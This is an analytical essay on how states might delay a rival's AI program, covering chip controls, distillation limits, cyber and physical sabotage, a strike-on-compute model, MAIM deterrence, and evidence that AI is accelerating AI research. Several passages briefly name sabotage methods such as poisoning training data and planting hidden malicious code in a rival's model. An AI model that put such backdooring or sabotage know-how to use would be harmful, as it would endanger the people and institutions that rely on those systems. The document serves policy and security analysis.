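# What Slowing a Rival's AI Program Buys When It Cannot Be Stopped

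## How states slow a rival's AI program, and what counts as a delay

A state competing with a rival in artificial intelligence (AI) can build faster or slow the rival down. It can slow the rival in ways that range from refusing to sell it computer chips to secretly damaging its data centres. Such actions are called sub-war measures if they stop short of open armed attack. The United States already uses trade controls to slow China. Writing about the sabotage of AI projects consists mostly of forecasts, and some of these consider sabotage by a state that is behind. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* works through a case in which China attacks American projects, and adds that Russia may have more reason to do so because it cannot otherwise compete.

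A state's AI program is often a set of private firms. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that American companies currently seem to have more motivation and ability to develop powerful AI than the US government does. The government can still buy what they build, and its defence AI office has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.

Months matter in this contest because the first state to develop far more capable AI might gain a decisive lead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Karl Mueller, a strategy analyst who writes with Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, also includes a capacity for autonomous self-improvement in AGI. The idea of an intelligence explosion comes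 from that capacity. It refers to rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI. A state that went through one first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Winning might still do that state serious harm, and Delaney reserves the term overwhelming strategic advantage for a position in which the winner suffers almost none. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that nobody holds the advantage unless some person or group remains in control of the leading systems.

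### Why states look for something short of war

The usual argument for measures short of war starts from the danger of attacking a nuclear power. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities stays dangerous to invade however good the attacker's AI is. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon doubts that AGI would change this, because a defender can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks or smuggle a bomb past a missile shield, and nobody can rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions. If AGI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, a rival reaching AGI is less of an emergency, so Fearon sees less reason for costly or extreme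 measures to prevent it.

According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Less drastic measures exist, and states have shown that they will use some of them. Delaney observes that cyberattacks are already a normal part of international rivalry, while missile strikes on another power's civilian AI projects lie far outside accepted conduct. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth in the model, yet the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This suggests that both sides have a strong incentive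 to sabotage each other, but it does not show that sabotage is inevitable, because a single round leaves no room for reputation or retaliation.

Measures short of war leave the rival's government in place, along with most of its engineers and industry. A rival that keeps funding its program and adapts after each setback will presumably still reach its goal, but later. The political scientist Jack Levy raises the same problem about outright attack in *Preventive War*, where he says that if the target can rebuild within a few years, the benefits of a strike may be too temporary to justify the risk. Milder measures carry less risk but also tend to do less damage, so whether they are worth using depends on what the extra time can be used for.

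### What each measure takes away

An AI program needs compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips), knowledge of how to build and train models, talented people, and money. Most measures short of war mainly affect one of these.

Export controls on chips reduce the compute a rival can add, but don't affect the chips it already owns. Controls on chip-making tools limit how many chips it can make for itself. A government can lift either control at will, but it cannot undo the rival's response. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites evidence that Chinese firms respond to controls by designing American parts out of their products or designing around the restrictions. A firm that has made this investment has less reason to buy from American suppliers again.

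A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent time on them in another country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), issued a rule to restrict this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Limits on rented compute are the easiest measure to reverse, because the chips stay where they are and the provider can reopen the account.

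Limits on model access mainly deny a rival knowledge. A follower with access to a stronger model can train its own model on the stronger one's outputs, a shortcut known as distillation. *Against racing to AGI* mentions recent accusations that developers have done this through ordinary customer access. Governments now have a precedent for restricting such access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an export-control directive that the US Commerce Department issued to Anthropic in June 2026, ostensibly over the cyber security risks of making a powerful model generally available. Slowing a foreign program was not the stated aim, but a government could use the same instrument for that. Such a directive would do less where developers release comparable models for anyone to download. A government can restore access later, but it cannot undo copying that has already happened.

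Cyberattack and covert sabotage can reach all four inputs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives as examples poisoning training data on the internet and interfering with a data centre's power supply or with chip manufacturing. Ruining a training run wastes compute and money, but the owner can start again. Delaney describes how China might plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or merely announce that it had, and leave the United States unable to trust the model for military work, even though the chips and researchers would be untouched. A physical saboteur could hire local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections, which would take away compute until the damage was repaired. Mueller's list of possible targets includes researchers and investors, whom an attacker might threaten in order to drive away talent and money. Assassination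 removes talent permanently, but it is near the limit of what any government would treat as short of war. The next steps on Delaney's ladder, missile strikes and nuclear detonations, are well past that limit.

Unlike an export control, which works for as long as it stays in force, a method of sabotage may work only once. Barnett and Scher ask whether the supply of usable methods would shrink towards zero as each side fixed the weaknesses that earlier attacks had exposed, a question that nobody outside the intelligence services is well placed to answer.

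### Measuring a delay

A delay is the extra time a rival needs to reach a given AI capability because of a measure, compared with what would have happened without it. If T(c) is the date at which the rival reaches capability c, then

delay(c) = T(c) with the measure − T(c) without it.

Denial means keeping the rival from ever reaching capability c. A lead is how much earlier one side reaches a capability than the other.

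Only one of the two dates in the formula can be observed. The other is a counterfactual estimate, and a rival can be late for reasons unrelated to any measure. Mueller suggests, for instance, that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American firms reach AGI first because it expects to put the technology to better use. If that strategy left a Chinese program two years behind, the program would have a two-year lag but possibly no delay. The delay can also be negative, if a measure speeds the rival up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Brookings commentary arguing that chip controls may be doing this in China, because scarcity forces engineers to use compute more efficiently.

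A leader that delays a follower by twelve months adds twelve months to its lead only if its own program continues at the same pace. If lost sales or retaliation slow the leader's program by three months, the lead grows by nine. If the follower sabotages the leader, each month of delay shortens the lead.

"Delay" also covers three effects with very different consequences. A measure can postpone the rival's progress without changing its later pace, slow that progress, or lower the level at which it stops. Suppose two programs each gain 20 points a year on an index of capability. At the start of 2030, Program A stands at 60 and Program B at 40, and A's government now acts against B. The table shows when each program reaches a given level, with each date referring to the start of the year.

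| | Level 60 | Level 80 | Level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
| Program B, no measure | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
| Program B, halted for a year, then as before | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 |
| Program B, progress at half speed | 2032 | 2034 | 2036 |
| Program B, progress as before up to a ceiling of 90 | 2031 | 2032 | never |

The delay seen early on is weak evidence of a measure's eventual effect. At the start of 2032, the halted program and the half-speed program have both just reached level 60, a year late. By level 100, the halted program is still one year late, but the half-speed program is three years late. The program with the lowered ceiling reaches level 80 on time, then stops for good halfway through 2032.

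Real measures don't fit neatly into categories, but a ruined training run is closest to a halt in the rival's progress, and a lasting chip shortage is closest to a slowdown. A measure permanently limits the rival's capabilities only if the rival never finds a substitute for what it has lost, which is a strong assumption about a determined rival. If it does find one, the measure has caused a long delay rather than a permanent limit.

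### Months ahead and capability ahead

A lead in months is a poor measure of power unless one also knows how much capability a program gains in those months. In the example, Program A reaches level 100 at the start of 2032. The halted and half-speed versions of Program B are both at 60 on that date, 40 points behind, but the halted version reaches 100 two years after A and the half-speed version four years after A.

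Conversely, the same lead in time can correspond to very different gaps in capability. If a follower retraces the leader's path L years later, and the leader has gained r points a year over those years, the gap is r × L points. A one-year lead is a 20-point gap when the leader gains 20 points a year. If the leader's progress jumps to 60 points a year, as it might early in an intelligence explosion, the same lead becomes a 60-point gap after a year at that rate. When progress levels off, the gap closes even though the lead in time has not changed.

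Delaney argues that the gap in capability between the two countries is what matters. On this view, reaching superintelligence a week early would not give one country supremacy, and China would be unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its systems stayed nearly as good as American ones. How long a lead must be to become decisive therefore depends on the pace of progress at the time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that if the leader slows down late in the period of rapid progress, the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

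### Preventive attack

States that fear a rival's rise have sometimes launched preventive attacks, using force now to stop the rival from becoming stronger later, without an imminent threat. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the state believes is about to come. Levy separates the two by motive. The pre-emptor does not want war but hopes to gain by striking first in one it thinks unavoidable, whereas the preventer wants to fight soon because it expects worse conditions later. Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, as would be a missile strike on a data centre to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence in two years' time.

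Levy reserves the term "preventive attack" for military force and counts covert action among the alternatives to it. Mueller uses the term more loosely, to include cyberattack and sabotage. Levy's narrower usage is more helpful for judging measures short of war, because it leaves open whether they replace the use of force or lead up to it. Mueller also argues that leaders' decisions depend more on what they believe about a rival's progress than on the progress itself, and this holds under either definition.

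### Rival views of what the time is worth

The most ambitious claim for delay is that temporarily setting a rival back can produce a lasting lead. If AI progress speeds up further AI research, a small advantage at the right moment could grow until the follower can't catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues instead that first-mover advantages in AI will probably not last long before competitors reach functional parity. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the leader is vulnerable to cyberattacks too, which makes a large advantage harder to build.

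A more modest claim is that delaying a rival gives the leader time for safety work. The leader could slow its own development to study how to control its systems and still finish first, which is known as spending the lead. The lead need not be permanent, but it must be long enough, and Barnett and Scher warn that the main safety problems may take years or decades to solve. Others see delay as bargaining leverage. Delaney argues that a state that starts with small acts of sabotage shows how seriously it takes the threat and leaves time for a settlement in which both sides slow down.

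Critics reply that slowing a rival does too much harm. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow China have disrupted global supply chains, and that the wider competition has impeded work on an international framework for safe AI. A state that expects to lose its lead may also find force tempting again, though Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider the probability of such a war low in absolute terms.

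## The argument that a determined rival can be delayed but not stopped

The value of a delay depends on how long it lasts. A common argument is that a determined rival will eventually make up for the delay. It can install new chips, concentrate the surviving ones in a single project, learn to manage with fewer, and copy what others have discovered.

### How a rival recovers

An attacker can destroy only the chips that exist. If a rival's compute triples every year, almost nine-tenths of what it will own in two years' time has yet to leave the factory. Suppose an attacker destroys a fraction f of the rival's compute in one day but leaves the supply of new chips alone. If the total would otherwise have grown by a factor of g each year, the rival reaches X times its old total late by

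delay in years = ln(1 + f/X) ÷ ln(g).

If an attack destroys 90 percent of a rival's compute, but deliveries continue at a rate that would have tripled its total each year, the rival is back at its old total after seven months. It reaches three times that total about three months late, and nine times about one month late. The delay shrinks because each year's deliveries are larger than the last, while the amount destroyed stays the same. If deliveries would only have doubled the total each year, recovery would take eleven months.

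A government can also give the surviving chips to one project. Suppose the leading developer holds a fifth of a country's compute, and an attack destroys 80 percent of the country's total. If the government gives that developer nine-tenths of what remains, it has 18 percent of the original total, almost as much as before. Its competitors and their customers bear the loss. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will centralise even without an attack to narrow the gap in compute, building clusters of 100,000 or more processors so that at least one Chinese lab can stay close to the American ones. A country can centralise only once, though, so a program that has already done so would gain little from this response after an attack.

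Better algorithms reduce the number of chips the rival needs. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute required for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a developer with a tenth of the compute it had planned on could make up the difference in about two years. At the high end, it would take about seven months. The developer would then reach a fixed level of capability, but it would not catch up with a leader whose algorithms are improving too. Improving algorithms also takes compute, since researchers have to test new methods.

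Engineers keep what they learned from using a data centre even if it is destroyed, and a follower can also take knowledge from the leader through distillation or theft. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that China could very likely steal an American model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained system. Theft would spare China the cost of training the model, but China would still need a great many chips to run it at scale.

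### A model of strikes on compute

In 2026, the researcher Felix Choussat modelled how long the United States or China could delay the other's AI progress by physically destroying compute.

In the model, the attacker tries to keep the defender below a threshold of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new method halves the computation needed to match an older AI system, effective compute doubles with no additional chips. Choussat takes the thresholds from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They correspond to milestones such as superintelligence and an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

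Choussat then forecasts how much compute each country would have if nobody attacked. The forecast combines the forecaster Romeo Dean's projection of growth in world compute with data from the research group Epoch AI on each country's share and how that share is divided among sites. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total. Choussat lowers this to 9 percent by the date of the strike, assuming the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and the rental of chips abroad.

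The model uses the AI Futures Project's account of software to link compute to progress. In that account, compute drives improvements in algorithms because researchers need it for experiments, and AI systems increasingly need it to design and run their own. Losing chips therefore leaves the defender with less compute for training and slows the improvement of its algorithms.

Finally, Choussat subtracts the destroyed compute from the forecast and compares when the defender reaches each milestone with when it would have done so without an attack. The scenarios differ in how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also hits chip plants, and whether it strikes once or repeatedly.

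| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres only | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain only | Plants that make and package advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the strike comes early |
| Medium | Data centres and supply chain together | Peak delay not much longer, but later strikes still work |
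| Maximal | Supply chain, 90 percent of existing compute, then 90 percent of new compute every month | Much longer delay |

The first row follows from how quickly the defender can replace lost chips. Attacking the supply chain does more because it removes chips the defender was counting on for later years, and the world has about ten advanced plants at most. Choussat estimates that losing them would probably eliminate more than 90 percent of future compute for years. By the time AI systems are plainly powerful, however, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs, so losing the plants matters much less. Attacking both the installed chips and the plants addresses this problem, because a defender that has lost its stock depends on new production again.

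Choussat summarizes the results as a delay of roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. Even that delay would require hitting at least several dozen sites in a nuclear power's territory, many of them with several buildings or power connections to destroy.

The defender can win back much of the lost time by centralising its compute. In the model, its government gives the leading company nine-tenths of all surviving compute and of everything built afterwards. The company stops serving customers, which would otherwise have taken 37 percent of its best compute at first and about 9 percent later, and uses everything for AI research. Centralising in the same month as a medium strike nearly cancels the delay. After a milder attack, the company can end up with more compute than it would have had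 in peacetime. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan intended to slow the American project might instead speed it up by alarming the US government into pooling the country's chips.

### What acts of war show about milder measures

Even if bombing can delay a rival's program by three years at most, an export control can delay it longer. The control may do less damage than a strike on any given day, but it keeps limiting the rival's access to each year's new chips. A cyberattack that ruins a training run is a one-time blow like a missile strike, and usually a smaller one, so it is even less likely to cause a delay of more than three years.

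The same simplified rival, whose compute triples every year, shows the difference. If nothing slows it, it has 3, 9 and 27 times its present compute after one, two and three years. The figures below leave out algorithms and centralisation.

| Measure | Delay at 3 times | Delay at 9 times | Delay at 27 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of chips destroyed once | 3 months | 1 month | 11 days |
| New deliveries halved for good | 6 months | 7 months | 7 months |
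| Growth cut from tripling to doubling each year | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |

Halving deliveries leaves the rival's existing chips intact, but it soon delays the rival more than losing nine-tenths of those chips would. Lowering the rate of growth is more effective still, because the delay keeps lengthening for as long as the restriction holds. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, goes further and expects a lasting compute advantage to reinforce itself, because the country with more compute can run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

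Trade controls also have an advantage in timing. Strikes on chip plants work best years before superintelligence, when a government has the least evidence to justify an act of war. A government can restrict sales of chip-making tools on much weaker evidence, so it can start while the restrictions are still effective. Whether they can keep the rival's growth down for years depends largely on how quickly the rival learns to make substitutes.

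The strike model cannot be used to measure how much such controls achieve, because its baseline already assumes that American restrictions cut China's share of world compute from 14 to 9 percent. Any delay from bombing is in addition to the effect of those restrictions.

### Testing the strike model's assumptions

Choussat assumes that the defender keeps building on its original schedule, with the government paying if necessary. Choussat acknowledges that investors and insurers would probably hesitate to replace data centres that an enemy had just bombed. If the state did not pay, the one-time loss would become a lasting cut in new deliveries, and the delay would be longer than the model predicts. The attacker in the model also hits only compute and its supply chain, so the three-year ceiling does not cover a campaign that drove away researchers or kept the electricity off.

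How long an attack on Taiwan's chip plants would delay a rival depends largely on how fast the chip industry could recover. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It also cites a much more pessimistic forecast, in which world microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A 20-month recovery would make the attack a familiar kind of setback, but under the longer forecast, a rival that had not yet installed the chips it needed could lose far more than five years.

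Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a rule of thumb that equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. This allows a rough check on the model's results. Destroying 90 percent of a country's compute is a tenfold cut, so an attacker who could keep the country at that level would gain one to two years, which is at the lower end of the model's range. A single strike should gain less, since the country would replace the chips.

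The rule would break down in an intelligence explosion. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI systems take over all the research inside an AI company. At that pace a tenfold gain takes two months on average, so a tenfold loss would cause a delay of about two months if software kept improving as fast as before. But software would improve more slowly, because the research also needs compute. Most of any longer delay at that stage would have to come from this slowdown, so the result is sensitive to how strongly progress in algorithms depends on compute. Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so this is the least certain part of the model.

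Forecasts of when that stage will arrive are also unstable. Over three months in 2026, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project moved their median date for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. An attack on chip plants that looks early under the first forecast may be too late under the second.

### When a control costs more than it can hold back

Trade controls escape the limit on one-time blows, but they can weaken in a different way. Sytsma (2026), of the think tank RAND, models in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* what happens to a control that stays the same while AI gets cheaper. Each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, it gets cheaper to reproduce as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it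 worth having. Governments must then hold back a growing number of actors they don't want to have it, and the burden of enforcement rises even though no government has changed its policy.

In a simple case, the cost of a capability falls by a factor of d each year, and a control multiplies that cost by k. The control then delays the date when an actor can afford the capability by ln(k) ÷ ln(d) years. If costs fall threefold a year, doubling the cost delays the actor by about eight months, and raising it tenfold delays the actor by about two years. To add another two years, a government must raise the cost tenfold again.

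Sytsma finds that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Judging by how the model works, the three conditions are probably that the capability keeps getting cheaper, that demand for it outgrows the access governments will tolerate, and that the resulting cost of enforcement outgrows what they can sustain. If so, governments have little power over the first condition, but they can decide how much access to allow and make enforcement more efficient. Sytsma's main advice on enforcement is to invest in methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows.

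The framework fits small states and criminal groups better than it fits a great power. Raising the price of a capability has the most effect on actors who are close to deciding it is not worth having, but a government that believes its survival is at stake will pay almost anything for it. A control delays such a rival only where the rival cannot quickly spend its way around it, as with a machine that only one or two firms know how to build.

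The framework also shows that holding back the main rival is only part of the task. *The Closing Window* describes a possible end to the trend, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and governments can probably no longer control AI through compute at all. Sytsma therefore recommends using the time to build defences and to control the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm. Those inputs may stay scarce after the models become common.

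### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

All of these calculations assume that the rival's determination is fixed. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a threat could change it. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Each great power would know that if it made an aggressive bid to reach superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project. Delaney describes the sabotage as cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on the compute and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. As long as the threat is convincing, neither side makes the attempt, so the delay continues without anyone having to carry out the sabotage.

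The proposal is both a forecast and a recommendation. Its proponents expect states to sabotage each other's projects because superintelligence would endanger their survival, and because AI infrastructure is expensive, exposed and slow to replace. They also want governments to prepare for this openly, so that each side knows what would provoke an attack. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a post introducing the idea, objected that its proponents kept presenting what they wanted to happen as inevitable. The objection has some merit, because a government that believed the forecast would build the tools for sabotage and so help make the forecast come true.

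A threat of sabotage can deter a rival by making it expect either that its project will fail or that the damage will outweigh the benefits of success. The strike model undermines the expectation of failure, because a state that keeps racing through the attacks eventually succeeds. Choussat concludes that relying on strikes to halt AI development indefinitely would be very risky. If the rival doesn't expect to fail, the threat can deter it only through fear of damage. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also doubts that sabotage can deny progress, and notes that the threatened responses extend to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

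A state has to notice a forbidden project before it can punish it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in the online AI policy magazine AI Frontiers, argues that this is harder than proponents of deterrence admit. MIRI adds that the red lines are unclear as well as hard to monitor. A nuclear missile launch is a distinct event, but research towards superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial work until late in the process. A better algorithm leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. Secrecy would make detection even harder, and CSIS expects China to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses in AI.

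Hendrycks answers in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that states can use their ability to sabotage a project as leverage to demand transparency. An AI system might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complies with the rules. This would help if the technology worked and both sides accepted it, but the leading country has the least reason to accept. As War on the Rocks explains, if a large enough lead brings a lasting advantage, the leader has no incentive to join, because warning the other side weakens that advantage. The follower would have to force the leader to open its projects by threatening to attack them, but to know which targets to threaten, it would need much of the information it was asking for.

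A threat must also be believable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially while superintelligence is only a theoretical possibility. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI common among technologists.

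In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that trying to build superintelligence is far from harmless. A state that alone possessed superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop weapons against which its rivals had no defence, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could therefore regard the attempt as an act of war. The reply is sound if leaders share this view of what superintelligence can do. If they think, as Fearon does, that nuclear weapons would still protect a country without advanced AI, they have little reason to risk a war over a rival's data centres.

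A recent attack shows that states can strike data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recounts how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. But Iran was retaliating for a military operation called Epic Fury, and the facilities were not on American soil, so the attack is weak evidence that a state would start a conflict with a nuclear power to slow its AI program.

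One successful attack delays a rival by only a few years, so even a state willing to attack would have to be able to do so repeatedly. The defender learns from each attempt. Choussat expects that after a few serious cyberattacks, American companies would disconnect their most sensitive clusters from the internet, divide their researchers into separate teams and screen employees more carefully. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let a project run on fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

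The proponents' remedy is an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes and beyond. MIRI is critical of the scheme as a whole but sees two merits in the ladder. It gives the rival a chance to back down at each step, and it lets an attacker who is unsure whether the milder methods work try them first. But the milder methods are the ones that lose their effect with use, which leaves the attacker with threats that are more dangerous to carry out and therefore less credible.

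The case for MAIM would be stronger if the lower steps alone were enough. Choussat allows that the threat of cyberattacks might keep states from handing AI research over to AI systems, or that the threat of economic collapse might restrain their leaders. There is no equivalent of the strike model for either threat, so a government that relied on them would not know whether they were likely to work.

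## The case that a temporary delay can buy a lasting lead

Measures short of war might delay a determined rival by only months or a few years. The most ambitious case for them is that a few months could be enough to secure a lasting lead if the delay comes when AI starts to speed up AI research. In Delaney's version, the first country to automate this research turns a small lead into a large one. It then uses the large lead to interfere with its rivals' AI programs and to build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

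Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has defended controls on chip exports to China partly by arguing that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can help make better AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2024 essay by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner as an example of the stronger view that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has asked whether one country could outgrow all the others economically.

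### What six months is worth

Suppose a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, six months later. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. Suppose instead that capability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the date in years and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. When s years remain until T, the leader's capability is 1/s and the follower's is 1/(s + 0.5), so the leader is ahead by a factor of

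1 + 0.5/s.

The factor rises from 1.5 at one year before T to 7 at one month before. If capability approaches a ceiling, the gap closes. The table compares the three cases. In the last row, each program halves its remaining distance to the ceiling every six months, and the leader is three-quarters of the way there at the first date.

| How capability grows | 12 months before T | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |
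|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| As 1/(T − t) | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Towards a ceiling | 1.5 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.08 |

A further delay also adds more to the leader's advantage near T. If a government sets the follower back another six months, the leader's advantage a year before T rises from 1.5 to 2. One month before T, it rises from 7 to 13.

Even in the second row, the follower is never more than six months behind. No real program becomes infinitely capable, so growth must slow before T, and the follower can then start to close the capability gap. Accelerating progress therefore gives the leader a short period of great superiority. The lead lasts only if the leader uses that period to keep the follower from catching up.

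### Whether progress would accelerate like this

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) examines the mathematics behind such curves. In a common model, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^r, where A is the AI's current capability. Growth is exponential if r is 1, but if r is greater than 1, capability approaches infinity at a finite date, as in the second row of the table.

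Recent work derives r from an economic theory of research. When AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, r = 1 + λ − β. The term λ measures how much adding researchers helps, given that some of them duplicate each other's work, and it equals 1 if no effort is lost to duplication. The term β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up only if λ is larger than β.

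The curve 1/(T − t) corresponds to r = 2, which is just beyond what this model allows, because λ is at most 1 and β is above zero. Lower values of r delay the explosion. A program whose capability is now growing at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year would reach T in one year if r were 2, in two years if r were 1.5, and in ten years if r were 1.1, which would give a follower far more time to respond.

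Ord's main objection is that these models treat improvement as continuous, whereas building a better AI system takes time. Ord calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time, and proves that capability can't reach infinity by a finite date unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough. An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the chips they run on. Working twice as fast, they achieve the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. If this pattern continued, speed would be infinite after four years.

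But training a model or making a chip presumably takes some minimum time. If each doubling in Solomonoff's example takes at least three months, a six-month lead settles at a factor of four, whereas with a one-month minimum it settles at a factor of 64. The size of a lead may therefore depend more on the shortest possible research cycle than on how explosive growth looks at the start.

Even if each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time, progress can still accelerate, because each round can bring a larger improvement than the last. If the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate progress at all, Ord considers the default outcome to be growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Suppose capability doubles at a rate that itself doubles every year. A six-month lead that makes the leader 1.5 times as capable as its rival today would make it 2.25 times as capable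 in a year, about 5 times in two years and about 26 times in three. Ord agrees that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all contest more likely.

In many of the models, A measures how much research AI can do on a given stock of chips. A leader whose A is seven times higher gets seven times as much work from each chip, but its AI is not necessarily more intelligent. Ord treats this as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. He notes that nobody has yet modelled a true explosion of intelligence.

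### The evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

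The main measurement is a capability index based on benchmark scores. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, but outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

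Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labour, with wide uncertainty. If physical compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. In a simple model where labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

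Cotra takes this as a sign that superintelligence may be much closer than most forecasters expected. But the estimate also implies that much of the gain is lost in the feedback loop, since a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the pace of progress. A lead compounds only if the pace keeps rising as the models improve. If the pace has doubled but now stays constant, a six-month lead is worth twice as much progress as before, but it won't keep growing.

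*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026, published by Forethought) divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson finds the first stage much stronger than expected, because two years of ordinary progress on the index seems to have produced a very large increase in labour. On the same evidence, the other two stages look only slightly stronger. Davidson, whose earlier work helped develop the idea of an intelligence explosion, concludes that one is now more likely but that "it could still go either way".

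Others doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would also give them more compute for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments use compute too. Tadepalli calculates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

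In a discussion thread, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have nothing to do with AI doing research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so they may have gained from the same training methods a year later. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined, which shows that a change in training methods can produce such a jump without any feedback loop.

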